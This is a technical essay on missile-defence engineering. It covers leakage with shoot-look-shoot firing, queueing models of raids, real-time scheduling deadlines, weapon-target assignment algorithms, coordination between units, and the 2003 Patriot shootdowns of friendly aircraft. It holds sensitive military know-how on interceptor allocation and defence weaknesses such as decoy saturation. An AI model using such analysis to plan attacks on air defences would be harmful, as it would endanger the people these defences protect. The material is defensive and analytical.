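| Over 15 s, up to 40 s | 2 | 9% |
| Over 40 s, up to 65 s | 1 | 30% |
| Over 65 s | 0 | 100% |

Leakage rises in steps as delay grows. The sixteenth second of delay more than triples it, but the next 24 seconds do not increase it further. Making a defence ten seconds faster may therefore reduce leakage greatly or not at all, depending on where the steps lie.

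A slow defence can make up for lost shots by firing several interceptors at once. If each has an independent chance of hitting, leakage depends only on the maximum number of interceptors fired at one threat. But the slow defence wastes more of them, because it cannot wait to see whether the first one worked. Firing up to three one at a time uses 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 = 1.39 interceptors on average instead of 3, since the second and third are often unnecessary.

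| Attempts that fit | Interceptors per attempt | Leakage | Average interceptors used | Missiles that a stock of 60 can meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, then 1, then 1 | 2.7% | 1.39 | about 43 |
| 2 | 1, then 2 | 2.7% | 1.60 | about 37 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.7% | 3.00 | 20 |

Atkinson and Kress put the price of an interceptor at 2 to 10 million dollars. In a long campaign, running out of interceptors may matter more than their price. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, considers a salvo of four interceptors per target a reasonable maximum, partly because the defence must track each one in flight and a later interceptor may home in on an earlier one by mistake.

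### The same average delay, twice the leakers

The defence above always reacts in exactly 15 seconds. Imagine a second one that reacts instantly half the time and takes 30 seconds the other half, so that its average is also 15 seconds. After an instant reaction it has 90 seconds, which is still only enough for three shots, because a fourth would require 100. After a slow reaction it has 60 seconds, enough for two. Its leakage is

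½ × 2.7% + ½ × 9% = 5.85%.

Of 1,000 missiles, about 27 get past the steady defence and 58 or 59 get past the variable one. If each missile that got through killed two people, the variation in reaction time alone would cause about 63 extra deaths. The two defences have the same average reaction time, so they would look equal in a test report that gave only that average.

Rounding causes part of this difference, because the 15 seconds saved by the instant reactions are not enough for another shot. But even if they were, variation in the delay would usually increase leakage. A fourth shot would reduce leakage by 1.9 percentage points, from 2.7% to 0.8%, whereas losing the third shot increases it by 6.3 points.

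Jitter can also help if the usual delay is slightly too long to allow a third shot. A defence that always takes 20 seconds never gets that shot and lets 9% of missiles through. One that takes 10 seconds half the time and 30 seconds the other half gets a third shot in half of all cases and lets 5.85% through. Cutting the steady delay by five seconds would still be better than adding jitter, because it would reduce leakage to 2.7%.

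### When the misses share a cause

Multiplying 0.3 by itself assumes that every miss is a separate piece of bad luck. At Dhahran, a second and third interceptor would have been useless because the battery had no track to fire at. Wilkening calls this a common-mode failure and treats it separately:

leakage = 1 − P × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ],

where P is the probability that nothing has spoiled all the shots at once, p is the kill probability and n is the number of shots. If P is 0.95, three shots leak 7.6% instead of 2.7%, and no number of extra shots can bring leakage below 5%. For a defence meant to stop all of ten warheads with 80% probability, Wilkening finds that P must be at least 0.978, however good or numerous the interceptors are.

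Shoot-look-shoot also depends on correctly judging whether each shot destroyed its target. Atkinson and Kress assume that the defence always judges this correctly, which they consider reasonable for physical interceptors. Wilkening describes reliable kill assessment as technically difficult, and the debris over Al Udeid supports that view. If the defence in the example wrongly counts one surviving missile in ten as destroyed after each of the first two shots, leakage rises from 2.7% to 6.0%, because the defence stops firing at those missiles too early.

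The kill probability may be far from what the designers expected. Wilkening gives 0.80 to 0.85 as the hoped-for value for interceptors of the late 1990s, but estimates that Patriot achieved between 0.09 and 0.25 in the 1991 war, possibly less. At 0.25, even three independent shots at each missile would let 42% of missiles through.

### A raid as a queue

In a raid, a missile can also get through because the defence is busy with others. A firing channel is the set of equipment, such as a launcher and a guidance radar, that one engagement occupies until its result is known. A defence with three channels can engage three threats at once. It can't engage a fourth until a channel is free, and the fourth may get through before then.

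Telephone engineers were the first to study this problem. In 1917 the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out how many calls a busy exchange would lose if callers who found no free line hung up. *Queuing with Impatient Customers and Indifferent Clerks* (1957), by D. Y. Barrer of the Institute for Defense Analyses, studied customers who wait for a while and then leave. Its introduction, reprinted in Improbable Research's *How waiting in line is like war* (2012), compares an attacking aircraft to a man who wants a haircut in his lunch hour. The aircraft is available for "service" only while it is within range. Barrer wanted to relate the rate at which a defence shoots down aircraft to how fast and accurately it fires, how often aircraft arrive and how long each one stays in range.

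Bocquet (2005), in *Queueing Theory with Reneging*, a review for the Australian defence department, applies Erlang's loss formula to interception. For three channels it is

B = (r³ ÷ 6) ÷ (1 + r + r² ÷ 2 + r³ ÷ 6).

B is the share of threats that arrive when every channel is busy. The load r is the arrival rate multiplied by the average engagement time, which gives the average number of threats that arrive during one engagement. For c channels, the top of the fraction becomes rᶜ ÷ c!, where c! means 1 × 2 × … × c, and the bottom is the sum of rᵏ ÷ k! for every k from 0 to c, with 0! equal to 1.

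If one threat arrives every 10 seconds on average and an engagement takes 20 seconds, r is 2 and B is 1.33 ÷ 6.33, or 21%. The last column of the table uses another formula from Bocquet's review, for threats that can wait up to 10 seconds for a channel.

| Engagement time | Load r | Lost if threats cannot wait | Lost if threats can wait 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 1 | 6% | 1% |
| 20 s | 2 | 21% | 11% |
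| 30 s | 3 | 35% | 26% |

These losses don't include interceptor misses. With a kill probability of 0.7 and one shot per threat, total leakage without waiting would be 45% in the middle row.

Three channels with 30-second engagements could meet every threat if the threats arrived at regular 10-second intervals. Losses occur because threats that arrive at random sometimes cluster. With an average gap of 10 seconds, about 39% of the gaps are shorter than 5 seconds, so the channels are sometimes all busy and at other times idle. Extra channels help, but a defence with 30-second engagements would need six to cut its losses to 5%. Three channels with 10-second engagements do almost as well.

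Under Erlang's formula, the chance that a new threat finds a free channel depends only on the average engagement time. Jitter doesn't change that chance, because short engagements free channels early and long ones free them late. Jitter still matters once a threat has a channel, because the interceptor must reach the threat in time to stop it. A test of a defence therefore needs to record both the average engagement time and its spread.

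The formula also assumes that threats arrive independently, but an attacker can easily time them to arrive together. If six missiles arrived at once against three channels and none could wait, half would get through, even if every channel was free beforehand. The formula describes a long, steady attack, so it overstates losses at the start of a raid, when every channel is free. It assumes that every channel can reach every threat, which is wrong for launchers that face different ways. It is most useful for rough comparisons, such as between buying a fourth channel and shortening each engagement.

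The waiting column is optimistic because it counts a threat as served if a channel takes it up within 10 seconds, however long the engagement then lasts. Barrer's companion paper, *Queuing with Impatient Customers and Ordered Service* (1957), also considers customers who leave when their time is up, even if they are already being served. That case is closer to missile defense, since a missile keeps approaching during the engagement.

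### A late answer counts as a wrong one

The computers inside a defence face similar deadlines, often of milliseconds. Engineers call a deadline hard if missing it could be catastrophic. Liu and Layland's influential 1973 paper, *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment*, distinguishes hard real-time systems, whose designers must guarantee each response within a fixed time, from soft ones, whose responses need only be quick most of the time.

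In *Real-Time Computing*, Shin and Ramanathan give the example of an air defence that must destroy an incoming missile within 15 seconds of detecting it. It must identify the missile within 0.2 seconds of detection, engage it within 5 seconds of detection, and launch an interceptor within another 0.5 seconds. That leaves at least 9.5 seconds for the interceptor to fly. If identification takes 6 seconds, the defence misses both the identification and engagement deadlines, even if the identification is correct.

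A schedule that finishes all the work sooner can still miss a deadline. Shin and Ramanathan compare two ways of sharing six tasks between two processors. The first completes everything in 26 units of time but finishes one task after its deadline of 16. The second takes 31 units and meets every deadline. Only the second is acceptable in a weapon, though an office would probably prefer the first.

The designer therefore needs to know the longest time a program can take, its worst-case execution time. Engineers in industry commonly run the program many times and note the slowest run. According to *The Worst-Case Execution-Time Problem* (Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, 2008), this generally underestimates the worst case, because tests cover only some of the possible inputs and starting conditions. The safe alternative is to analyse every path through the program together with a model of the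 processor, and calculate a limit that no run can exceed. This limit is usually too high, so the designer pays for computing power that is mostly unused.

Modern processors make a program's longest possible running time hard to calculate. They keep recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory, and fetch everything else from slower memory. The same instruction can take several orders of magnitude longer depending on what the processor did before. Assuming the worst at each step and adding up the times can still give too low a total. Wilhelm and colleagues describe a processor on which finding an instruction in the cache could make the whole program slower, because the processor then ran ahead on a wrong guess and had to undo the work.

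Chips with several processor cores are another source of jitter because programs on different cores compete for memory. Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues (2026), in *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms*, propose measuring how much each pair of programs slows the other down and preventing the worst pairs from running at the same time. Their model of these slowdowns predicted them with 72% accuracy on a small four-core computer. That can help a programmer find trouble spots, but it is not nearly accurate enough to guarantee that programs will finish on time.

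The operating system also affects delay. *Interference-free Operating System* (2024) reports tests in which a program was set to wake up every 50 microseconds. The longest delay under openEuler, a modified version of Linux, was 8.7 times shorter than under ordinary Linux and 4 times shorter than under a real-time version. These are only the longest delays measured, so the true worst case could be longer. A missile flying at 1,000 metres per second covers a metre each millisecond, so even a brief unexpected delay can spoil a gun's aim.

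### Deciding which work comes first

A computer with enough capacity can still miss deadlines if it does its work in the wrong order. Suppose it must update a track every 20 milliseconds, which takes 10, and redraw the operator's screen every 50 milliseconds, which takes 20. Together these tasks occupy 90% of its time. If the screen comes first, the computer works on it for the first 20 milliseconds and misses the first track deadline. If the track update comes first and can interrupt the screen, the computer finishes the first update after 10 milliseconds. It then starts the screen, pauses for a second update, and finishes the screen after 40 milliseconds, so both tasks are on time.

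This is fixed-priority scheduling, in which each task has a permanent rank and a higher-ranked task interrupts a lower one. Liu and Layland proved that the best fixed ranking puts the most frequent task first, provided that the tasks are independent and each must finish before its next turn. A task waits longest when all the higher-ranked tasks need the processor at the same time, so the designer can check that case instead of every possible sequence. They also showed that two tasks always meet their deadlines if together they use no more than 83% of the processor's time, and that any number of tasks do so below about 69%. Some combinations work above these limits, as the example does at 90%, but the designer must check them individually. These results all depend on correct worst-case times.

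In a large raid the computer may have more work than it can finish. If it serves requests in order of arrival, it can reach a point where every answer comes too late. Suppose that one track arrives every 8 seconds, the computer needs 10 seconds to classify it, and the answer is useless 20 seconds after the track arrives. Each track waits 2 seconds longer than the one before. The sixth is finished just in time. The seventh starts with only 8 seconds left, so it expires before the computer is done, and so does every track after it, even though the computer is always busy. If the computer instead skips any track that it can no longer finish in time, it loses only one in five. Bocquet calls a computer that doesn't skip a "dumb server" and finds that skipping hopeless cases substantially improves results.

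Something similar could happen on AWACS, the US Air Force's flying radar station. Its tracking computer processed radar reports in order of arrival, which was roughly the same on each sweep. According to Clark, Jensen and colleagues, in *An Adaptive, Distributed Airborne Tracking System*, an overload could therefore leave the same region of the operators' screens without updates for several sweeps, whether or not that region mattered. An enemy could deliberately cause such an overload. Operators could reduce the load by turning down the radar's sensitivity, but they might then miss small but dangerous objects.

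Clark and colleagues built a prototype that gave each track a value based on its importance, its accuracy and how close the computer was to losing it. The computer then chose the work with the greatest total value. The demonstrations used 10 to 14 radar reports at a time, a third of them for important tracks. When the computer could process only about 33% of the reports, the important tracks kept almost perfect quality, and the others averaged about 4.5 on a scale of 0 to 7. At about 10% capacity, the computer lost some of the less important tracks but none of the important ones. A fixed ranking by importance would not easily achieve this, because the computer would neglect ordinary tracks even when a quick update could save them.

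The prototype only monitored the sky. A computer that controls a weapon must also keep tracking airliners, even though they may pose no threat, so that the defence doesn't fire at them or across their paths. The designer should let the computer drop screen effects, routine records and duplicate calculations first, and stop it from firing into any area where it no longer updates civilian tracks. An attacker could exploit that rule by flooding the radar with decoys until the defence stopped firing, so the computer needs enough spare capacity to keep civilian tracks current in the largest raid it is designed to face.

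## What random target choice costs a defence

A defence with up-to-date tracks and free launchers can still waste interceptors by sending several at one missile and none at another. This happens when a fault scrambles the choice of targets, or when separate units choose without communicating. The missiles that get through as a result add to those that get through because engagements are slow. Engineers can easily calculate the number of extra missiles with a long-established standard formula for judging a choice of targets.

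### The assignment problem

Solving the weapon–target assignment problem means making the expected loss as small as possible. The expected loss is

Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i | An interceptor, numbered from 1 to M |
| j | A threat, numbered from 1 to N |
| Vⱼ | The value of what threat j would destroy |
| pᵢⱼ | The kill probability of interceptor i against threat j |
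| xᵢⱼ | 1 if interceptor i goes to threat j, otherwise 0 |
| Πᵢ | Multiply the results for all interceptors |
| Σⱼ | Add up the results for all threats |

For each threat, the product is the chance that every interceptor sent at it misses. Multiplying this by V gives the expected loss from that threat. An interceptor sent elsewhere has an x of 0, and any positive number to the power 0 is 1, so it doesn't affect the product.

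*On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula and requires every interceptor to go to exactly one threat. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) lets an interceptor stay on its launcher and adds the cost of each one fired to the loss. The second version is safer for a real weapon, because a computer that must use every interceptor will fire its last one at a missile heading for an empty field. Neither version includes the harm of shooting at a misidentified friendly aircraft, so the defence has to rule out that mistake before it assigns interceptors.

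The problem of assigning weapons to targets is almost as old as guided missiles. *A Target-Assignment Problem* (Manne, 1958) showed that linear programming, a standard method for problems in which effects add up, would usually come close to the best answer. *On Optimum Target Assignments* (denBroeder, Ellison and Emerling, 1959), written at Lockheed's missile division, solved the case in which only the number of targets destroyed matters, and gave a step-by-step method for targets of different value.

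The general case is much harder. Ten interceptors and ten missiles allow ten billion possible assignments, and each further interceptor multiplies that number by ten. Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in *Weapons Allocation Is NP-Complete* (1986) that the problem belongs to a large family for which nobody knows an exact method that is always fast. Such a method for any one of these problems would give one for them all. The proof leaves open whether the computing time of every exact method must grow exponentially with the size of the problem, although Hosein and Athans (1990) took it to show this in *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I*. It also concerns the hardest cases of ever larger problems, so a computer may still find the best assignment for a particular raid quickly.

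### Ten interceptors against ten missiles

Suppose ten missiles are flying towards ten equally valuable buildings, and the defence has ten interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.8. If it fires one at each missile, two missiles get through on average.

Now suppose that each interceptor picks a missile at random, regardless of what the others pick. It has a 1 in 10 chance of picking any particular missile and then an 0.8 chance of stopping it, which makes 0.08 overall. The average number of leakers is

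10 × (1 − 0.08)¹⁰ = 4.3.

Choosing targets at random more than doubled the number of missiles that got through, even though the interceptors were just as good and every one was fired at a real missile. The table shows how interceptors were wasted.

| Interceptors that pick the missile | Missiles, on average | Leakers, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.49 | 3.49 |
| One | 3.87 | 0.77 |
| Two | 1.94 | 0.08 |
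| Three or more | 0.70 | Less than 0.01 |
| Total | 10 | 4.34 |

Four-fifths of the missiles that get through were never fired at. An average of 2.6 other missiles each draw two or more interceptors, and most of the extra interceptors reach a target that the first would have destroyed anyway.

When a defence fires twenty interceptors, two at each missile, 0.4 missiles get through on average, compared with 1.9 if the interceptors choose their targets at random. Random choice makes twenty interceptors only about as effective as ten coordinated ones. Atkinson and Kress give a price of 2 to 10 million dollars per interceptor, so the ten extra interceptors would cost the defence 20 to 100 million dollars.

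Hong (2026), in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats*, proved that no plan beats an even spread when the threats are identical, the interceptors are identical and the defence fires them all at once. The proof is that if one missile has at least two more interceptors assigned to it than another, moving one across always reduces the expected number of leakers. In the example, assigning three interceptors to one missile and one to another leaves 0.008 + 0.2 = 0.208 expected leakers, while assigning two to each leaves 0.08.

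Random choice does more harm when the interceptors are good. If the kill probability in the example were 0.3, ten interceptors would leave 7 leakers when coordinated and 7.4 at random, because most missiles would get through in any case. In one of Hong's examples, a defence fires 18 interceptors with a kill probability of 0.9 at 20 threats. It misses 3.8 threats on average with an even spread and 8.7 with random choice. Hong also found that the gap narrows when interceptors are plentiful, since random fire then seldom leaves a missile with no interceptor aimed at it.

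An even spread also works well when the defence fires in rounds and checks the results in between. In *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a defence that can fire a fixed number of interceptors per round. For identical threats, they proved that spreading each round's interceptors evenly over the survivors minimises the average time needed to clear the attack. It also gives the best chance of destroying every threat before a deadline.

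### When one missile matters more

Suppose one of the ten missiles is heading for a hospital. If ten interceptors choose at random, none of them targets it 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and it survives 43% of the time overall. Reserving two interceptors for it cuts its chance of survival to 4%.

Reserving an interceptor for the missile aimed at the hospital leaves eight for the nine other missiles, so one of those gets through. To see whether this trade is worthwhile, suppose that the missile aimed at the hospital would kill 100 people and each of the others would kill 2.

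| Plan for ten interceptors | Chance that the hospital missile survives | Other leakers | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 43% | 3.9 | 51.3 |
| One for each missile | 20% | 1.8 | 23.6 |
| Two for the hospital missile | 4% | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Three for the hospital missile | 0.8% | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| Four for the hospital missile | 0.2% | 4.2 | 8.6 |

The best plan lets through almost as many missiles as random choice does, but about one-seventh as many people die. The number of missiles that get through is therefore a poor measure of a defence when some missiles would kill more people than others. Using a fourth interceptor on the hospital missile does more harm than good, because that interceptor would save more people elsewhere.

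How many interceptors to reserve for the missile heading for the hospital depends on the values people enter beforehand. A second interceptor is worth reserving only if that missile would do more than 5 times as much harm as each of the others, and a third only if it would do more than 25 times as much. If someone has entered the hospital as a warehouse, the computer will assign it a warehouse's share of the interceptors, and the operator's screen may show no sign of the error.

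Several missiles may also be heading for the same place. Hosein and Athans therefore distinguish between valuing each threat and valuing each asset the defence protects. Suppose five missiles are flying at each of two fuel depots, one hit destroys a depot, and the defence has ten interceptors with a kill probability of 0.8. With one interceptor per missile, each depot survives only if all five of its interceptors succeed. This happens 33% of the time, so an average of 0.66 depots survive. If the defence gives up one depot and sends two interceptors at each missile aimed at the other, that depot survives 82% of the time, which raises the average to 0.82. Hosein and Athans call this a preferential defence.

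Unlike an even spread, such a defence requires knowing where each missile is going. *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm* (Naeem, Masood and colleagues, 2009) describes it as highly sensitive to uncertain data. If the computer mistakes which depot a missile is heading for, it may use interceptors on the depot it was supposed to give up and leave gaps in the other's defence. Depots and towns also differ morally. The formula would abandon a town as readily as a depot if that raised the expected number of survivors, and a government may reasonably refuse to let a computer make that choice.

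### Rockets that need no interceptor

Iron Dome applies the simplest form of the idea of unequal stakes. Its radar tracks a rocket for the first part of its flight, and its computer uses that path to predict where the rocket will land. If the predicted point is on open ground, the rocket has a V of zero in the formula, and the system lets it fall. The prediction works because an unguided rocket can't change course after its motor burns out.

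Suppose 100 rockets arrive, 30 heading for a town and 70 for fields, and the defence has 60 interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.8.

| How the defence chooses | Interceptors used | Rockets that hit the town |
|---|---|---|
| Fires at 60 of the 100 rockets without predicting where they will land | 60 | 15.6 |
| Fires two at each rocket heading for the town | 60 | 1.2 |
| The same, but wrongly ignores 5% of those rockets | 57 | 2.6 |

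Selection prevents more than nine-tenths of the hits. But if the computer wrongly ignores 5% of the dangerous rockets, the remaining hits more than double, because every ignored rocket gets through, compared with 4% of those engaged twice. Wrongly engaging 5% of the 70 harmless rockets would do less harm, wasting seven interceptors.

A designer can allow for errors by drawing the protected zone wider than the town. Suppose a wider zone reduces the share of dangerous rockets ignored from 5% to 1% but brings in ten harmless ones. With 60 interceptors, hits would rise from 2.6 to about 3.8, because many dangerous rockets would then get only one interceptor. With 80 interceptors, hits would fall from 1.9 to 1.5. The best width for the zone therefore depends on how many interceptors are left, so a fixed width will be wrong for part of a long campaign.

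If people have moved into an area that the map still shows as fields, the computer will correctly predict where the rocket lands and still ignore it. Updating the map costs far less than an interceptor. Measurements of the system's performance also need to include the rockets it ignored. A success rate based only on engagements can stay at 90% while target selection gets worse, because it leaves out every rocket that the computer wrongly let fall.

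### Exact, greedy and learned methods

The simplest way to handle threats of different value is a greedy method, in which the computer assigns interceptors one at a time, each to the threat where it reduces the expected loss most. Hosein and Athans prove that this gives the best possible allocation when the kill probability depends only on the threat, not on the interceptor. In the hospital example, it would find the plan that assigns three interceptors to the hospital missile.

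The greedy method can fail badly when interceptors differ. Suppose two missiles threaten equally valuable buildings, and interceptor B is poorly placed to reach missile 2.

| Kill probability | Missile 1 | Missile 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Interceptor B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The greedy computer starts with the best single match and fires A at missile 1. It then fires B at missile 2, because B would stop slightly fewer missiles on average as a second shot at missile 1. An average of 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 missiles get through. Swapping the two interceptors would let through an average of only 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

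An exact method avoids such traps by proving that no better assignment exists. For decades, exact methods seemed too slow. In *Algorithm Suite for SDI MidCourse Weapons Allocation* (1987), Bell Laboratories chose rules of thumb for the American Strategic Defense programme because the problem is NP-complete. Hosein and Athans thought that the still harder problem of valuing assets ruled out "any hope" of an efficient exact method.

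For the basic problem, Pytlak and colleagues tested several methods on an ordinary desktop computer, and the fastest was one that Bertsimas and Paskov had published in 2025. It chooses one package for each threat instead of deciding separately where each interceptor goes. A package is a set of interceptors for one threat, with the resulting expected loss already calculated, and no interceptor can be used twice. The number of possible packages is enormous, so the method starts with a few promising ones and adds another only if a calculation shows that it could reduce the total expected loss.

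This method solved a test with 400 interceptors and 400 targets in about half a second. With 10,000 of each it took 184 seconds, but no real battery faces a raid of that size. The number of interceptors affects the solving time as much as the number of targets does. With 5,000 targets, the method took 22 seconds for 5,000 interceptors and 1,169 seconds, or almost 20 minutes, for 7,500.

Pytlak and colleagues also simulated a defence that fires in three rounds and reassigns its remaining interceptors after each. With 400 interceptors against 400 targets, checking the results between rounds roughly halved the value of the surviving targets. The number of survivors stayed at about 40, because the defence used the information to concentrate on the most valuable targets. With 20 interceptors against 80 targets, checking made almost no difference, because the defence had hardly any interceptors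 left to redirect. The simulation assumed that the defence always knew which targets it had destroyed and that no new ones appeared, so a real defence would probably gain less from checking.

Learned methods are designed to plan further ahead. In a long battle, the best use of an interceptor depends on every situation that might follow, and the number of these doubles with each additional target. A neural network can learn to estimate the future loss from each situation instead of calculating it. According to Pytlak and colleagues, simulations of this approach have taken several hours for problems with up to 60 interceptors and 60 targets. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the network also decided how many interceptors to save for later attacks, and a designer can do the training before any battle starts.

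A newer proposal, *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), uses a large language model to direct the assignment as the situation changes. It also describes a common shortcut, in which the computer scores every pairing of interceptor and target and looks for the best total. A second interceptor sent at the same missile then counts as much as the first, so all the interceptors may go to the missile with the best score unless the designer also limits the number per target.

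| Method | Quality of the answer | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread | Best possible for identical threats and interceptors | Negligible |
| Greedy | Best possible if only the threats differ, sometimes poor otherwise | A few steps per interceptor |
| Exact, as tested by Pytlak and colleagues | Best possible or very close to it | 0.5 seconds for 400 against 400 |
| Learned, as reported by Pytlak and colleagues | Approximate, but takes later attacks into account | Several hours for up to 60 against 60 |

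For a single raid on one battery, exact methods now look good enough to be the default choice. The best reason to use another method is that a missile defence needs a guaranteed limit on solving time, and a half-second result in a test doesn't provide one.

### An answer at every moment

An anytime algorithm avoids this problem. It produces a usable answer almost at once and keeps improving it until the deadline, when the defence uses the best answer found so far.

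A designer can build one from the methods above. The computer first spreads the interceptors evenly, which takes almost no calculation. It switches to the greedy plan if that is better, then tries exchanging pairs of interceptors. In the example with two missiles, a single exchange reduces the expected leakers from 1.0 to 0.4. An exact search can run at the same time, and it also produces complete assignments before it finishes. The defence gets the best possible plan if the search finishes in time, and usually loses little if it doesn't. Chen and colleagues found in simulations that simple greedy rules came close to the best possible results even when some threats were harder to stop than others.

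Constantly improving the plan can make a weapon behave erratically. Suppose a gun needs two seconds to turn from one drone to another and the computer revises its plan every second. If two plans are almost equally good, small changes in the tracks may make the computer alternate between them, and the gun will swing back and forth without firing. The designer can prevent this by having the computer change a plan only when the gain exceeds the loss from switching.

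Another solution is to keep each plan for a fixed period. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) describes such a scheme for defender drones. At the start of each short period, the computer ranks the attackers by how dangerous they are and pairs them with defenders that can reach them before the period ends.

### Units that cannot talk to each other

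The discussion so far has assumed that one computer chooses targets for the whole defence. When several ships or batteries protect the same area, each has its own computer, and they must agree on who shoots at what. Olwell and Washburn point out in *Internetting of Fires* that long-range weapons increase the need for this coordination, because shooters far apart can now reach the same targets.

Mammadov and colleagues propose that the units agree by exchanging bids. Each bid states how much the expected loss would fall if a unit sent one of its interceptors at a target. The units share their lists of bids, and every unit merges the lists and ranks them in the same way. It accepts the best bid, deletes all others that involve the same interceptor or the same targets, and moves on to the next. The deletions matter because a second shot at a missile is worth less once another unit has taken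 the first. Mammadov and colleagues prove that the gains from the remaining bids add up, so the units can accept many of them at once.

In 100 small simulated problems, with up to five targets and three units, this method came very close to the best possible assignment after one or two rounds of messages. It is also an anytime algorithm, meaning that the units have a usable plan after every round and can stop there.

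The weak point is the communication link between units. In each round, every unit waits for the lists of all the others, so if one ship's radio fails, the rest could still be waiting when the missiles arrive. The units therefore need a time limit for each round and a rule for what to do if a list is missing.

Some obvious rules for choosing targets are worse than random choice. Close-in guns usually take the most imminent threat first, which is sensible for one gun. But if ten separate units with one interceptor each apply that rule to the ten missiles from the earlier example, all within reach of every unit, they could all fire at the same missile and leave the other nine unengaged.

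| Rule when the link is down | Average leakers out of ten |
|---|---|
| Every unit fires at the most imminent missile | 9.0 |
| Each unit guards its own sector, and missiles enter sectors at random | 4.8 |
| Each unit picks a missile at random | 4.3 |
| Unit 1 takes the first missile to arrive, unit 2 the second, and so on | 2.0 |
| The same, but units 6 to 10 cannot see the third missile | 2.8 |

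If every unit follows the same sensible targeting rule, all ten interceptors go to one missile and the other nine get through. Random choice at least spreads the fire. Giving each unit its own sector does slightly worse than random choice here, because several missiles may enter one sector while the unit next door has no target. This method would work perfectly if one missile entered each sector.

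Numbering the units in advance gives the same result as full coordination and needs no messages during the attack, provided that all units see the same missiles in the same order. If half the units miss one track, their numbering of the missiles shifts by one place and nobody fires at the sixth missile, but the result is still much better than with random choice. The units can agree on their numbers in port or at the start of a watch, so a broken communications link does little to justify uncoordinated fire.

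### Being unpredictable on purpose

Game theory still offers a good argument for some randomness. In the Colonel Blotto game, two commanders secretly divide their forces among several battlefields, and the larger force on each battlefield wins it. Any fixed division loses to an opponent who knows it, so a good player varies the division at random. *Systems Defense Games*, a discussion paper from the Cowles Foundation at Yale University, connects this game with system defence and with command and control.

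Suppose a defender has one interceptor, which can guard only one of two equally valuable depots, and an attacker has one missile. The interceptor's kill probability is 0.8. If the defender always guards the same depot, the attacker will learn this and destroy the other. If the defender secretly tosses a coin each night to decide which depot to guard, the attacker will target the unguarded depot half the time and destroy it. The rest of the time, the attacker will target the guarded depot and destroy it with probability 0.2. The expected loss per attack therefore falls from 1 depot to 0.6 without any extra interceptors.

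However, the odds have to be right. Suppose one depot is worth 3 and the other 1. If the defender always guards the valuable depot, the attacker does best by hitting the other, and the defender loses 1. Guarding the valuable depot seven nights out of eight reduces the expected loss to 0.9, whichever depot the attacker chooses. But choosing by a fair coin toss would leave the valuable depot unguarded half the time, and an attacker who aimed at it could expect to destroy 1.8. That is twice the loss at seven-to-one odds, and far more than the loss with no randomness at all. A software fault or a confused operator is very unlikely to produce odds of seven to one.

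Secrecy helps before the attack, while the enemy is still deciding where to aim. Once an unguided rocket is in the air, it can't change course in response to the defender's choice, so choosing an interceptor's target at random causes the same waste as in the earlier examples, with no benefit. Guided missiles and drones can change course, but the defence still gains nothing by not firing at some of them.

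A defence can be unpredictable and coordinated at once. There are 3,628,800 ways to match ten identical interceptors with ten missiles so that each missile gets exactly one. Each way lets 2 missiles through on average, so a central computer can pick one at random without weakening the defence, and the attacker can't predict which launcher will fire at which missile. If ten units each pick a missile at random instead, the attacker still can't predict the result, but an average of 4.3 missiles get through. The computer should draw once for the whole defence, and only from plans that are equally good. It should also record the random number it used, so that investigators can replay the engagement and tell a deliberate choice from a fault.

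## The Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in Iraq, 2003

The calculations so far have assumed that every track is a real threat. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries twice fired at friendly aircraft after their computers reported incoming missiles. The shots killed two aircrew in a British Tornado and one in a US Navy F/A-18. In the same weeks, Patriot probably stopped every Iraqi missile it fired at.

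The United States deployed up to 40 Patriot batteries, and four allies deployed another 22. Their task was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no orders to defend against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Therefore, nobody set out to shoot at an aircraft in either incident.

### The Tornado: a descending jet that fitted the rules

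The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry into the shooting down of a Tornado on 23 March. At 2:48 a.m. local time, the jet was returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend towards the base, its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a battery's screen showed the symbol for one coming straight at the crew. The battery sent an IFF challenge and received no answer. The crew fired, as their rules of engagement allowed, and the interceptor hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

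Several safeguards could have prevented the shot, and the inquiry found a weakness in each.

| Safeguard | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Classification rules | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so a descending jet could fit them |
| Encrypted IFF (Mode 4) | The Tornado's equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about |
| Unencrypted IFF (Mode 1) | The battery had not loaded the codes |
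| Link to headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| Return route | The planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries |
| The crew's judgement | Training had stressed generic threats and quick reactions rather than false alarms |

The board of inquiry wanted much tighter classification rules, based on the known threat from Iraq. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defences, points out that a computer given too precise a description of a missile will overlook one that flies slightly slower or arrives from a different angle. That risk would probably have been small in this case, because the programmers could have tightened the rules by removing missiles that Iraq did not have.

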